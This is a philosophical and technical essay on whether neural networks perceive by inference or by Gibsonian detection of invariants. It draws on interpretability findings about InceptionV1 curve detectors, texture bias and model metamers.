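An ordinary inference has premises and a conclusion. Ritchie (2022), in *Recognizing why vision is inferential*, gives the example of someone who sees distant birds on a raised nest in a waterway, knows why people build such nests, and works out that the birds are probably ospreys. It is hard to find premises or a conclusion in a forward pass, which multiplies and adds numbers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines unconscious inferences as the stages through which a neural network, biological or artificial, reaches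 decisions about ambiguous input. But that definition makes every classifier an inferring system, so it doesn't answer the objection.

Kiefer answers it by arguing that inference does not have to proceed like a written argument. Kiefer draws on the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who describes inference as changing one's whole set of beliefs to make them more coherent while altering them as little as possible. Someone who believes *P*, and also that *P* implies *Q*, need not conclude *Q*. If *Q* is absurd, they may decide that *P* doesn't imply it, and which belief they give up depends on everything else they believe. Hinton and Sejnowski's network works in a similar way. A quantity called energy measures how badly the current hypotheses fit the input and each other, and the network tends to lower this energy as it settles. Kiefer concludes that this process is literally inference.

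Some philosophers, such as Paul Boghossian, think that inference requires more. He holds that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, which no unit in a network does. Kiefer replies that people can reason without being aware of it, as when someone wakes from a nap with the solution to a problem, and that animals can plausibly reason without any sense that their reasoning is correct. Another reply is a regress argument, which Ritchie uses against the demand that a system represent its own rules. If every rule had to appear as a further premise, applying that premise would need another rule, and so on, so at some point a system must go from premises to conclusion without representing a rule for doing so.

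The premises must still be capable of being true or false. Donald Davidson and Tyler Burge deny that sensory stimulation can serve as a premise, because it causes perception without being evidence for it. Kiefer suggests that an image-like state could consist of many small claims, such as claims about the brightness or edge at each point. In InceptionV1, an edge unit's activation would then be the claim that there is an edge there. This works only if the unit represents edges in the strict sense, since a state that can never be wrong cannot be a premise. Kiefer accepts that inference depends on representation in this sense, because if any state could count as true or false, almost any process would count as inference.

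Kiefer's defence is weakest for the networks that interpretability researchers study most. Kiefer admits that the recognition half of the Helmholtz machine arguably does not infer in Harman's sense, because in a single upward pass the network does not settle into a stable state and higher-level expectations cannot change the lower levels. Training makes the resulting states more coherent, but it ends before the network classifies a new picture.

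The shadow unit makes the difficulty concrete. Its minor premise is the input that indicates a blurred or sharp edge. Its major premise ought to include the fact that 30% of dark patches are shadows, but that number appears nowhere in the unit. The bias mixes it with another fact, how often shadows and painted patches have sharp edges:

−2.35 = ln(0.3 / 0.7) + ln(0.2 / 0.9)

Kiefer would say that the weights represent such regularities implicitly, and Helmholtz also allowed that the major premise need not take the form of a proposition. But one could equally say that the unit only behaves as if it had the premise. Nico Orlandi argues more generally that Bayesian perception needs no hypotheses.

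In a larger network, experiments could help decide between these descriptions. Suppose another unit is active in sunny scenes and adds 1.25 to the shadow unit's *x*. The output for a blurred edge then rises from 0.77 to 0.92, the correct answer when 60% of dark patches are shadows. An activation now carries the prior, and an experimenter can change it separately from the evidence about the edge. If changing it altered the output as Bayes' rule predicts, over many different edges, there would be good reason to call it a premise. The case for calling prior knowledge a premise is much weaker where that knowledge exists only in the weights.

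### The argument from invariance

Ritchie thinks the ambiguity of images is a poor reason to believe in unconscious inference. People see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump, as though they assumed light comes from above. This bias could be part of how the visual system is wired, without the system representing it. But other cues override the bias easily. In one experiment, researchers used touch to suggest a different direction of light, and people's judgements shifted to match. Ritchie answers that the wiring may itself be flexible.

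Ritchie argues that object recognition provides a better reason. The difficulty there is the reverse of ambiguity, because one object can produce endlessly many images, depending on the angle, distance and lighting. A person who recognises an osprey in flight has never seen exactly that image before, and has to apply what they learned from earlier ospreys to a new view. Generalising from past experience to a new case is what people ordinarily call induction.

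According to Ritchie, in all the main theories of object recognition, the visual system builds a representation of the present object and matches it against stored ones. The theories differ in details, such as whether the stored representations describe an object's three-dimensional parts or particular views of it. In one version, each image is a point in a space and each kind of object is a region. If a new image falls within the osprey region, the visual system classes the bird as an osprey, even if no earlier image produced that exact point.

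An image classifier fits this description well. Its last layer typically stores a set of weights for each category, takes the dot product of each set with the activation vector, and assigns the label with the largest result. The network learns these weights from past photographs, and they also work on new ones. Ritchie's argument therefore extends to classifiers if a region of activation space can be a vehicle with content, an assumption Ritchie acknowledges.

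Ritchie claims only that recognition and inference share features that help to explain recognition, not that recognition is inference in the everyday sense. This supports the constructivist claim that networks use knowledge from past experience. But "hypothesis" also suggests that a network represents a possible cause of its input as something that might be false, and generalising from past cases doesn't require that. A program could generalise by storing a million labelled photographs and giving each new one the label of its closest match.

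### A network with human-like biases

More direct evidence could come from errors, which Gregory considered important clues to how perception forms hypotheses. When people judge the tilt of a line in a noisy image, their judgements shift towards horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in natural scenes. But when the noise is mainly inside the observer, for example because the image appeared only briefly, their judgements often shift away from those orientations.

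Bayes' rule accounts for the attraction, since a poor image gives the prior more influence. In 2015, Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained the repulsion by adding the assumption that the brain represents common orientations more precisely. In their model,

√*J*(θ) ∝ *p*(θ)

where *p*(θ) is how common the orientation θ is and *J*(θ), the Fisher information, measures how precisely the internal code distinguishes it from its neighbours. Suppose a line is tilted 27 degrees from horizontal, and internal noise moves its code by one step in either direction. Steps are smaller near horizontal, so one direction might give 24 degrees and the other 32. The average is 28, slightly further from horizontal than the true tilt.

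Wei and Stocker built the prior into their model by hand. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, tested whether a network could learn the prior. They generated 20,000 small images of striped patches, mostly close to horizontal or vertical, and mixed them with varying amounts of noise. An encoder compressed each image into five numbers, and a generator turned sets of five numbers into images, much like the two halves of the Helmholtz machine.

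A third network, the discriminator, received an image and five numbers and learned to tell whether the pair came from the encoder or the generator. The training was adversarial because the encoder and generator learned to make their pairs indistinguishable to the discriminator. They also learned to reproduce each image from its code.

The network accurately reproduced the orientations in clean images. As the noise increased, its reconstructions moved towards horizontal and vertical, and they still clustered there when the input was pure noise. The stripes in the pure-noise reconstructions could not have come from the input, so they must reflect what the network learned in training. Jeon and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the reconstructions. The best-fitting precision rose steadily as the images became clearer, as expected if the network relies more on the input when it is clear.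 The encoder's Fisher information was also highest for the common orientations, in line with Wei and Stocker's assumption.

The evidence for repulsion is less direct. The researchers added random noise to the codes themselves, decoded the results and calculated a best single estimate of the orientation. These estimates shifted away from horizontal and vertical. The shift grew with the amount of noise and became steeper under a rule that penalised large errors more heavily. The learned code therefore has the uneven spacing that produces repulsion, but the researchers supplied the noise and the decision rule. They also compared the results with people's only qualitatively, without a fit to human data.

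Jeon and colleagues discuss an earlier study that gives reason to doubt that every network would behave this way. In 2022, Ari Benjamin and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained to reproduce its input also represented common orientations more precisely, but the difference faded as training finished.

The most important result for the constructivist view is that a network can learn a prior from examples and rely on it when the input is poor. It is harder to tell whether the network represents hypotheses. As Ritchie points out, many different processes can conform to Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian model that fits the network's outputs doesn't show which process produced them. For example, an encoder that had learned a fixed mapping from images to codes, with noisy images mapped near the common orientations, would produce the same attraction to those orientations without representing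 a prior or any alternative orientation.

A better test would check whether the five numbers separately encode the orientation and its uncertainty. If changing only the uncertainty made the generator rely more on the common orientations, the network would be using that uncertainty as inference requires. Related experiments test whether models hold several alternatives at once.

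## The ecological view that networks detect structure

Constructivists argue that perception needs prior knowledge because one image is compatible with many scenes. The American psychologist James J. Gibson thought this problem came from treating a still image as the input to perception. A person who walks around receives a changing pattern of light, and Gibson held that this pattern has enough structure to determine what is there. He set out this theory in three books between 1950 and 1979. The ecological view originates in it, and holds that internal states register structure already present in the environment, without inference.

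### Gibson's theory of perception

Light from the sun or a lamp bounces off the surfaces in a room and reaches every point in it from all directions. Its brightness from each direction depends on how the surfaces are arranged. Gibson called this structured light the ambient optic array. It exists at a point whether or not an eye is there, so the information in it is outside the observer. Gibson's memo *The Puzzle of the Retinal Image* therefore bases the study of vision on the detection of this information rather than on the image at the back of the eye.

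The array is slightly different at every point, so it changes as an observer moves. Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, describe how everything in view streams outwards from the point a walker is heading for, and inwards when the walker goes backwards. The outward flow is an invariant, a pattern that stays the same while colours, shapes, lighting and other features of the stimulation change. It also specifies forward movement, because in normal surroundings it occurs only when the observer is moving forward. Specification is stronger than correlation. Dark clouds correlate with rain but don't specify it, because they often pass without rain.

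Some invariants are available even in a still photograph. *Debt-free intelligence* (Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues) gives the example of the horizon, which is always at the observer's eye level. Suppose a photograph taken on flat ground shows a tree whose base is 40 pixels below the horizon and whose top is 80 pixels above it. The part below the horizon is as tall as the camera is high, so the whole tree is 120/40 = 3 times that height. This ratio is the same at any distance.

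Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer them. *Affordances* gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to a person but only standing to a bird. On this theory, a person sees directly that a chair would make a good seat, rather than first detecting its shape and colour and then working this out.

An animal perceives with its whole body, by moving its eyes, turning its head and walking. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson notes that each kind of movement affects the light differently. Turning the head sweeps the field of view across the array, moving a hand brings a distinctive shape into view, and walking makes the array flow. An animal can therefore explore until it finds the invariant it needs. Gibson called the detection of invariants "pickup" and compared it to resonance, as when a string vibrates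 in response to a note.

### Time to contact

The standard example of an invariant is the time until an approaching object arrives. Suppose an object of width *W* is at distance *D* and approaches at a constant speed *v*. If it is small compared with its distance, the angle it spans at the eye, in radians, is about

*θ* = *W* / *D*

As *D* shrinks, the angle grows at the rate

*θ′* = *Wv* / *D*²

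Dividing the first by the second removes the width and leaves

*θ* / *θ′* = *D* / *v*

which is the time to contact. Researchers call this ratio tau.

An object 1 metre wide, 20 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second spans an angle of 0.05 radians, which grows by 0.025 radians per second. An object 2 metres wide, 40 metres away and closing at 20 metres per second produces the same two numbers. An observer with only this information could not tell which object was coming, or its size, distance or speed. But dividing the angle by its growth rate gives the time until either object arrives, 2 seconds, which is the one quantity the observer needs to get out of the way.

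Faries and Raja cite many psychology and neuroscience experiments in which observers used tau to control their behaviour. But tau is right only under certain conditions. If the first object is a car that brakes steadily at 2.5 metres per second squared, it takes 4 seconds to arrive, although tau at the start is still 2 seconds. If it brakes harder than that, it never arrives. Gibson's followers regard such conditions as facts about the environment in which a perceptual system works, rather than assumptions the system has to represent.

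### When "pickup" explains something

*How direct is visual perception?* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1981), the best-known criticism of Gibson, argues that "pickup" explains nothing unless something limits what can count as an invariant. Without such a limit, one could explain how people recognise shoes by saying that they pick up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes share. One could also say that the art historian Bernard Berenson recognised paintings by Leonardo da Vinci by picking up the property of being a Leonardo. These statements explain nothing because they would fit any successful perception.

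The same objection applies to networks. Saying that the car unit in InceptionV1 detects the invariant "being a car" only repeats the unit's label. Tau does not have this problem, because one can define it from the angle and its rate of growth without mentioning contact. An ecological explanation of the car unit would also have to describe a pattern in the pixels, such as windows above wheels, and show that this pattern reliably accompanies cars in the photographs the network receives.

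Fodor and Pylyshyn consider several limits that Gibson might accept, including one that allows only properties that scientific laws connect with patterns of light. This works for the texture and slope of surfaces but excludes most affordances, since there is presumably no law about how edible things in general structure light. They conclude that people pick up only certain properties of the light and must infer everything else about the objects around them. In a reply defending Gibson the same year, Turvey, Shaw and colleagues note that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept his claim that people could perceive affordances directly if laws connected affordances with the light. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether such laws exist.

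Errors are another difficulty for Gibson. A balloon 1 metre wide, 20 metres away and swelling by half a metre per second, spans an angle of 0.05 radians that grows by 0.025 radians per second. These values are the same as for the approaching object, so an observer might duck. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain such errors as failed inferences. Gibson's followers often say that the perceiver missed some of the available information, as when a bird flies into a window. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the same light may be enough for a person to notice the window, so the difference must lie in what happens after the light arrives.

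They are right that the difference is internal, but it need not be an inference. If training strengthened a unit's connections because fast expansion usually meant something was approaching, the unit's function is to detect approach. Its response to the balloon is an error by that standard, even if the network has no premises or hypotheses.

### How much work detection takes

David Marr, a neuroscientist who helped found computational vision research, objected in his book *Vision* (1982) that detecting invariants is itself an information-processing problem, and a much harder one than Gibson realised. The calculation of tau takes one division, but a network that receives video first has to find the edges of the object in each frame, separate them from the background and match them between frames. Suppose it does this for two frames taken 0.1 seconds apart. The object is 20 metres away in the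 first and 19 metres away in the second, so the angle grows from 0.05000 to 0.05263 radians. Then

0.1 × 0.05000 / (0.05263 − 0.05000) ≈ 1.9 seconds

which is the time remaining at the second frame. "Resonance" doesn't describe any of these steps.

The philosopher Gary Hatfield thinks that followers of Gibson can accept this. According to *Gibsonian representations and connectionist symbol-processing*, Gibson's followers rejected the idea that the mind manipulates symbols like those in a computer program, but an information-processing account of pickup need not involve such symbols. In *Gibson and Gestalt*, Hatfield adds that the mechanisms neuroscientists have found for pickup can reasonably be said to construct something. These mechanisms combine information and include nonsymbolic representations that are not available to the person as a whole.

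Hatfield's position makes the contrast between the two views less sharp, since a network could construct an estimate of tau from edges and angles without forming any hypothesis about what is approaching. The views still differ on which intermediate quantities the network calculates. An ecological network would calculate the time directly from the angle and its growth. A constructivist network might assume a typical width for the object, use it to infer the distance and the speed, and divide the distance by the speed.

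The outputs of these two networks would not show which was which. If the constructivist network assumes a width of 1 metre, it infers a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second. If it assumes a width of 2 metres, it infers 40 metres and 20 metres per second. It answers 2 seconds in both cases, because the width cancels. An experimenter could distinguish the networks by changing the activations so that a probe for distance reads 40 metres while a probe for speed still reads 10 metres per second. The constructivist network should then answer 4 seconds. The ecological network should have no distance estimate to change, or changing it should not affect the answer.

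### Autoencoders and loans of intelligence

Gibson's ideas have also entered the debate about how a network could acquire a code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a theorist who calls a brain state a signal takes out a loan of intelligence, because a signal needs something that can read it. To repay the loan, the theorist has to explain the reader without assuming another intelligent reader inside it.

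Davies-Barton and colleagues apply this argument to theories that treat perception as communication between the world and the brain. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the information in a message *i* is

*h*(*i*) = log₂(1 / *P*(*i*))

where *P*(*i*) is the probability that the receiver gives to the message in advance. If there are four equally likely messages, each carries 2 bits. If the receiver expects one of them half the time, that one carries only 1 bit. The receiver therefore needs to start with a list of possible messages and their probabilities. It also needs the code: a single dot means "E" to someone who knows Morse code and nothing to anyone else. A brain that decodes light would similarly have to know what might be out there, how likely each thing is and which patterns of light go with it. It could not have learned this by perceiving, because on this theory perceiving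 already depends on it. Some neuroscientists answer that natural selection supplied the knowledge.

An autoencoder seems to detect structure in its input without outside help. It is a network trained to reproduce its input, usually through a middle layer too small to carry the input unchanged. The first half, the encoder, has to find regularities that let it compress the input, and the second half, the decoder, uses them to rebuild it. Training only compares the output with the input, so nobody has to label the data or supply a code.

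Davies-Barton and colleagues consider whether autoencoders contain hidden loans. A variational autoencoder, a common type that performs approximate Bayesian inference, needs initial assumptions about how codes and inputs are related. All autoencoders work best on certain kinds of data, such as data in which only a few causes are active at once or in which causes change slowly. A standard textbook calls these conditions implicit prior beliefs. Davies-Barton and colleagues reply that the conditions are knowledge for the designer and not for the network, which never uses them as the content of any message.

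Davies-Barton and colleagues quote the psychologist William Warren on the larva of the water beetle, whose prey floats at the surface of a pond. The larva benefits from an eye spot and a circuit that responds to light because light comes from above, but it does not have to represent that fact. They conclude that autoencoders are better understood as attuned to structure in their input, in Gibson's sense, than as systems that decode messages.

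This is a good argument against the need for a ready-made code, but it doesn't favour the ecological view over the constructivist one. The Helmholtz machine also learns its code from unlabelled pictures, and its designers describe it as learning to infer causes, so if learning explains where the code comes from, it does so for both views.

A network can also find structure that is not information in Gibson's sense. Suppose an autoencoder learns from photographs by several cameras, one of which adds a yellow tint. The network would probably use part of its code for the tint because this would reduce its error, but the tint carries no information about the scene. To show that an autoencoder has picked up ecological information, researchers would need to describe the invariants in its training data mathematically and relate its activations to them. Davies-Barton and colleagues present this as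 future work. They add that invariants like tau exist only in data that change over time, so training would require video.

### Fitting data without a model of their causes

Davies-Barton and colleagues place autoencoders in a wider family that the neuroscientist Uri Hasson and colleagues described in 2020 as "direct fit" models. Such a model has very many adjustable weights and learns from data that cover almost every situation in which it will be used. It handles new cases by interpolation, estimating them from similar past cases, and needs no explicit model of what produced the data.

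Suppose a program stores the squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, but has no rule for squaring. To estimate the square of 3.05, it averages its stored values for 3.0 and 3.1, which are 9 and 9.61. The result is 9.305, and the correct value is 9.3025. For the square of 20, it can only extend the line through its last two points, which gives 299 instead of 400. Inside the range of its data, the program does nearly as well as one that contains the rule. Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and modern networks have so much data that they rarely need to go outside the range of that data.

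If that is right, good performance on ordinary photographs is no evidence that a network contains a model of the causes of images. But photographs are harder to interpolate than numbers. Averaging two pictures of dogs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure, not a third dog. A network can interpolate usefully between the pictures only after its layers have turned them into activation vectors for which intermediate values are meaningful. Direct fit explains little about how the layers do this, which is the part interpretability researchers want to understand.

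Some of the answer may lie in the images themselves. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned templates. Training reduced the total

reconstruction error + *λ* × penalty for active templates

where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty made the model describe each patch with only a few templates. Most of the templates turned into short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to the patterns that activate cells early in the visual cortex. Nobody had told the model about edges. When Olshausen and Field used artificial images made from other components, such as striped gratings, the same procedure recovered those components, so the edges did come from the photographs.

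The penalty was also necessary. Principal component analysis, which minimises reconstruction error for a given number of templates without such a penalty, produces templates that spread over the whole patch. The early edge units in networks like InceptionV1 may therefore reflect real structure in photographs, but what a network finds also depends on the training objective. The experiment does not rule out the constructivist view either, because the total that Olshausen and Field minimised has the same form as the one that follows from Bayes' rule with a prior under which most templates are absent.

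### Opacity as a problem of theory

Faries and Raja use Gibson's theory to argue that networks are so hard to understand because of the theories researchers bring to them, rather than because of the networks themselves. Engineers often need no theory of perception, because a network that predicts forest fires is useful even if nobody understands it. Cognitive scientists usually look for computations and representations, but they have no clear way to match these with millions of weights. The network remains a black box to both groups.

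Faries and Raja propose that researchers studying how a network judges time to contact start by assembling videos in which tau is available. If the network is a model of a perceiving brain, and brains perceive by detecting ecological information, then the network must be detecting tau, and researchers can ignore colour, shape and everything else that varies. Faries and Raja also predict that some measure of the network's overall activity will change in step with tau, as experimenters have found in recordings of brain activity.

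But a network may not use tau even when the videos provide it. Suppose every object in the videos is 1 metre wide and approaches at 10 metres per second. The angle alone then gives the time to contact. An object spanning 0.05 radians, for example, is 1 / (10 × 0.05) = 2 seconds away, so the network can ignore how fast the angle grows. Testing the network on a 2-metre object 40 metres away, approaching at the same speed, would reveal this. That object also spans 0.05 radians, so the network would still answer 2 seconds, although tau and the true time are 4 seconds. Researchers would have to vary size and speed to rule out this shortcut, and other datasets could have shortcuts that are harder to notice.

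Activity that changes in step with tau would also be weak evidence that a network uses tau. If a network answers correctly, its output activation follows the time to contact, whether the network used tau or estimates of distance and speed. Faries and Raja acknowledge that their proposal doesn't explain how a network detects ecological information. They recommend altering a network's parameters and giving it inputs designed to make it fail. These are sensible ways to find out, but they don't depend on Gibson's theory. The theory mainly helps here by suggesting what a network might be detecting, so that researchers can test for it.

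### Bayesian processing as biased wiring

The philosopher Orlandi accepts many constructivist models but, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, poses the most direct challenge to the constructivist view. Orlandi starts from the point noted earlier that Bayes' rule doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. If an image were compatible with endlessly many scenes, the visual system would have endlessly many hypotheses to consider. Something has to reduce them to a few, such as "bump" and "hollow" for a shaded disc. General assumptions, such as that light comes from above, are too broad to do this, so the incoming signal must do most of the narrowing. Orlandi then asks why the signal could not also determine which of the remaining hypotheses wins.

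To explain how it might, Orlandi turns to natural scene statistics, the study of which patterns are common in large collections of photographs and what usually causes them. One of its findings helps explain why a grey disc looks lighter on a dark background than an identical disc does on a light one. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what fraction it reflects. A disc that sends 40 units of light to the eye could be reflecting 40% of 100 units or 80% of 50. In photographs of natural scenes, bright surroundings usually go with strong light. The disc on the light background is therefore more likely to be a dark surface in strong light, and people see it as darker. According to Orlandi, they do so because their visual systems are attuned to this regularity, not because they use knowledge of it as a premise.

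However, the signal alone does not always determine what is perceived. A bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below can produce the same image, so any preference for the bump has to come from the observer. Orlandi accepts this but describes the preference as a bias, a connection that makes the system more likely to go from one state to another. Plants that grow towards light are biased in this sense, but we don't usually think they have beliefs about the sun.

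Orlandi gives several reasons for treating Bayesian priors as biases rather than representations. They are not like maps, pictures or sentences, and they don't seem to have the function of being accurate about anything. Only the perceptual system can use them, whereas a person can use an ordinary belief in many kinds of reasoning. Argument doesn't change them, just as it doesn't dispel an illusion, although repeated experience can change them. Orlandi also denies that states in the early stages of vision are representations, because they detect conditions that are present and pass on an effect, whereas a representation can stand for something absent. On this account, only the percept at the end of the process, such as "bump", is a representation.

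A review of Orlandi's book *The Innocent Eye* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Bayesian models assign probabilities to hypotheses about things in the world, such as the shapes of objects, so if the models are correct, something in the visual system seems to represent those shapes before the percept appears. Orlandi answers that a system can behave as if it were testing hypotheses without having any. Scientists have built successful Bayesian models of retinal cells in salamanders and rabbits, and those cells presumably have no hypotheses.

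Orlandi extends the argument to artificial networks, where connections can be seen as biases and early and middle units as mere causal links. This fits the simple shadow unit from the discussion of Bayes' rule, whose prior exists only in its weights, but not the extended version, where another unit's activation carries the prior and other parts of the network could use it. Determining whether a prior is a bias or a premise therefore requires examining each network, partly to check how many of its parts respond to the prior.

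The claim about early units depends more on terminology. A wheel unit in the middle of a classifier could meet Harding's three conditions for representing wheels, but Orlandi also requires that a representation guide action and have some independence from what is present to the senses. An image classifier's hidden units have little of that independence, because the input photograph determines all their activations.

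### Text as an environment

Language models are a hard case for the ecological view. Faries and Raja limit their proposal to networks that serve as models of cognitive systems, and Gibson wrote about animals that move. A language model has no eyes or body to move, so it is unclear what affordances a chair could have for it. In pre-training, it receives fixed passages of text, and its predictions don't affect what comes next. A model in use is somewhat closer to Gibson's perceiver, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. If it can search the web or run code, its actions also affect what it reads next.

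Text contains invariants. In "The secretaries near the cars have", the form of the verb depends on the subject, not the nearest noun. Replacing every noun or inserting a long clause before the verb doesn't change this relation. This description meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand because it refers to a pattern in the text, not to what the model does. Marr's point also applies, since the model has to identify the subject before it can use the pattern. For grammar, then, it is reasonable to say that a language model detects structure in its environment.

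This is much harder to extend to facts about the world. The outward flow of light specifies movement because of the way light travels, but no physical law ties words to the world in this way. People constantly write about absent and imaginary things, so the sentence "It is raining" doesn't specify rain. Gibson himself distinguished knowledge that comes through words from direct perception. A defender of the ecological view could accept reliable correlation instead of specification, but then it would be unclear whether a feature is about rain or about how people write about rain.

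Direct fit carries over to language models more easily, because it requires only a great deal of data and doesn't require the data to specify anything. If a model is trained on a large share of all published text, its training data will contain something similar to most sentences it is given. But some text requires information that it doesn't state. For example, if a bowl in a story holds seven apples, and Sam eats two and Ana eats one, four are left, even though "four" appears nowhere in the story.

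Suppose a probe could read "four" from the model's activations before any question about the apples, and changing those activations changed the model's later answer. The model would then have a state that stands for something absent from its input, which is close to what Orlandi requires of a representation. One could still call the number an invariant, because every story with the same quantities has the same answer. But the model would have to subtract to detect it, and Gibson meant his theory to explain perception without such intermediate steps.

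## Layered representations in vision and language models

A model needs intermediate steps to work out how many apples are left in a story, and its layers carry out those steps. In the standard picture of an image classifier, the first layers represent edges, and later layers represent curves, then parts, then whole objects. Introductions to deep learning often describe networks this way, but Olah and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well real networks fit the description.

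### How InceptionV1 detects curves

One well-documented piece of such a hierarchy is a family of ten units in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The layers lead up to them in steps:

- Layer 1 has units for short edges at an exact position, with a particular side dark.
- Layer 2 has units for edges that tolerate small shifts and respond whichever side is dark.
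- Layer 3 has units for lines and very small curves, built from short edges.
- Layer 4 has units for larger curves, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.
- Layer 5 has the ten curve units, which lack that second response.

Olah and colleagues read the last step directly off the weights. Each layer 5 unit receives input from a 5-by-5 grid of positions in layer 4. The weights from the layer 4 unit with the same orientation are positive along an arc and close to zero or slightly negative elsewhere. The weights from units with the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. In effect, the calculation tests for a matching piece of curve at each point of the arc.

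A simplified version has five points along the arc, with a weight of +1 for a matching piece at each point, a weight of −1 for an opposing piece, and a bias of −3. A complete arc gives 5 − 3 = 2, and an arc with one piece missing gives 4 − 3 = 1. A straight line matches only at the middle point and gives 1 − 3 = −2, while an arc that bends the other way gives −5 − 3 = −8. The ReLU sets both negative totals to zero.

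Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found the same ordering when they studied how one of the ten units responded to photographs. Clean curves activated it strongly, while flattened or interrupted curves activated it weakly. Straight lines left it near zero, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation gave the most negative totals.

This unit responded to curves, although someone might have labelled it a clock detector because many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks. A unit's total before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so the researchers could calculate how much each unit in the layer below contributed to it. They turned these contributions back into pictures and found that curves in the photographs were responsible. They also drew curves alone on plain backgrounds. Some drawings pushed the activation 24 standard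 deviations above its average, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference.

It is less certain that the unit responds only to curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images that activated the unit most strongly were reliably curves, but the unit is active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly and often for images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. When images were weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the rest were faint curves that the labelling had missed. The unit is also fragile, because a barely visible change to a drawn curve could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

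The same group then tested its account of the weights by building curve units with weights set by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the trained units did. The mechanism the group described is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, although many small weights into the trained units remain unexplained.

Further up the network, units for circles, spirals and rounded surfaces receive strong input from the curve units. One unit in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other orientations, which was puzzling. Photographs then showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues say it is a judgement call whether to describe a unit at this depth as detecting a shape or an object.

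### Why depth helps

Circles, spirals and rounded surfaces all contain curves, so the units that detect them can share the same ten curve detectors as inputs, which reduces computation. In an invented example, detecting one curve from edges takes 100 multiplications, and the next layer has 40 shape units that each use 6 curves. Computing the ten curves once takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 multiplications, and combining them takes another 40 × 6 = 240, for a total of 1,240. If every shape unit needed its own curve detectors, the total would be 40 × 6 × 100 + 240 = 24,240.

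For some problems, the advantage of computing in steps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Checking whether an odd number of 20 switches are on takes 19 steps if each step combines the result so far with one more switch. A flat list of every pattern with an odd number of switches on would have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries.

Depth also helps a network handle variation, such as the direction an object faces. For three layers, InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and the two groups inhibit each other. Later units respond to both. Olah and colleagues point out that training could have produced something much cruder, such as a unit for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Keeping the two orientations separate preserves the arrangement of the parts, so a unit for a head with a neck, for example, responds only when the head is on the correct side.

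### Texture, metamers and comparisons with the brain

InceptionV1 has units for curves, but its labels may still depend mainly on texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 96% of people's answers, 31% of those from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and 22% of those from ResNet-50, a later network.

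Layered networks can also learn to use shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture a useless clue, it chose the shape 81% of the time. Larger models trained on more data also rely more on shape. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that Google described in 2023 chose it 87% of the time. The preference for texture is therefore mostly specific to the ImageNet classifiers of the 2010s and their training, but researchers have documented the hierarchy from edges to objects most closely in these same networks.

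Model metamers are a more general problem. These are images that produce nearly the same activations at some layer as a natural image does, although the two may look nothing alike. To make one, researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the activations at the chosen layer match those for, say, a photograph of a car. In a network without feedback, every later layer depends only on that layer, so the network also labels the adjusted noise "car".

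In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues asked people to identify metamers, images that produce nearly the same response in a network layer as a natural image does. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but for most networks, those made from late layers looked like noise or meaningless patterns. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so much of what a late layer is insensitive to is specific to that network. Training on deliberately perturbed images made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not close the gap between people and networks. A late unit can therefore respond to cars from every angle, as the standard picture says, and respond equally to images in which nobody would recognise a car.

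Some researchers have supported the standard picture by pointing out that activations in image classifiers predict recordings from the brain's visual areas better than other models do. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object that good predictions don't show a shared mechanism. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, but the two work in different ways. Shape, colour and texture also tend to occur together in photographs, so a network that uses texture could predict the responses of a brain that uses shape.

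Bowers and colleagues direct much of their criticism at Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. One of its datasets varied the size, position and orientation of objects, and another compared photographs with line drawings. Brain-Score averages over these conditions, which discards the comparisons that could reveal what a network responds to. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge networks by controlled experiments instead, and they claim that current networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision.

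In replies published alongside the article, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one. Bradley Love and Robert Mok objected that a checklist of laboratory findings favours small models that fail what they consider the most basic test, recognising objects at all. Both replies defend neural networks as a research programme, but neither gives a reason to infer from a high prediction score that a particular network has the brain's hierarchy, so the criticism of that inference stands.

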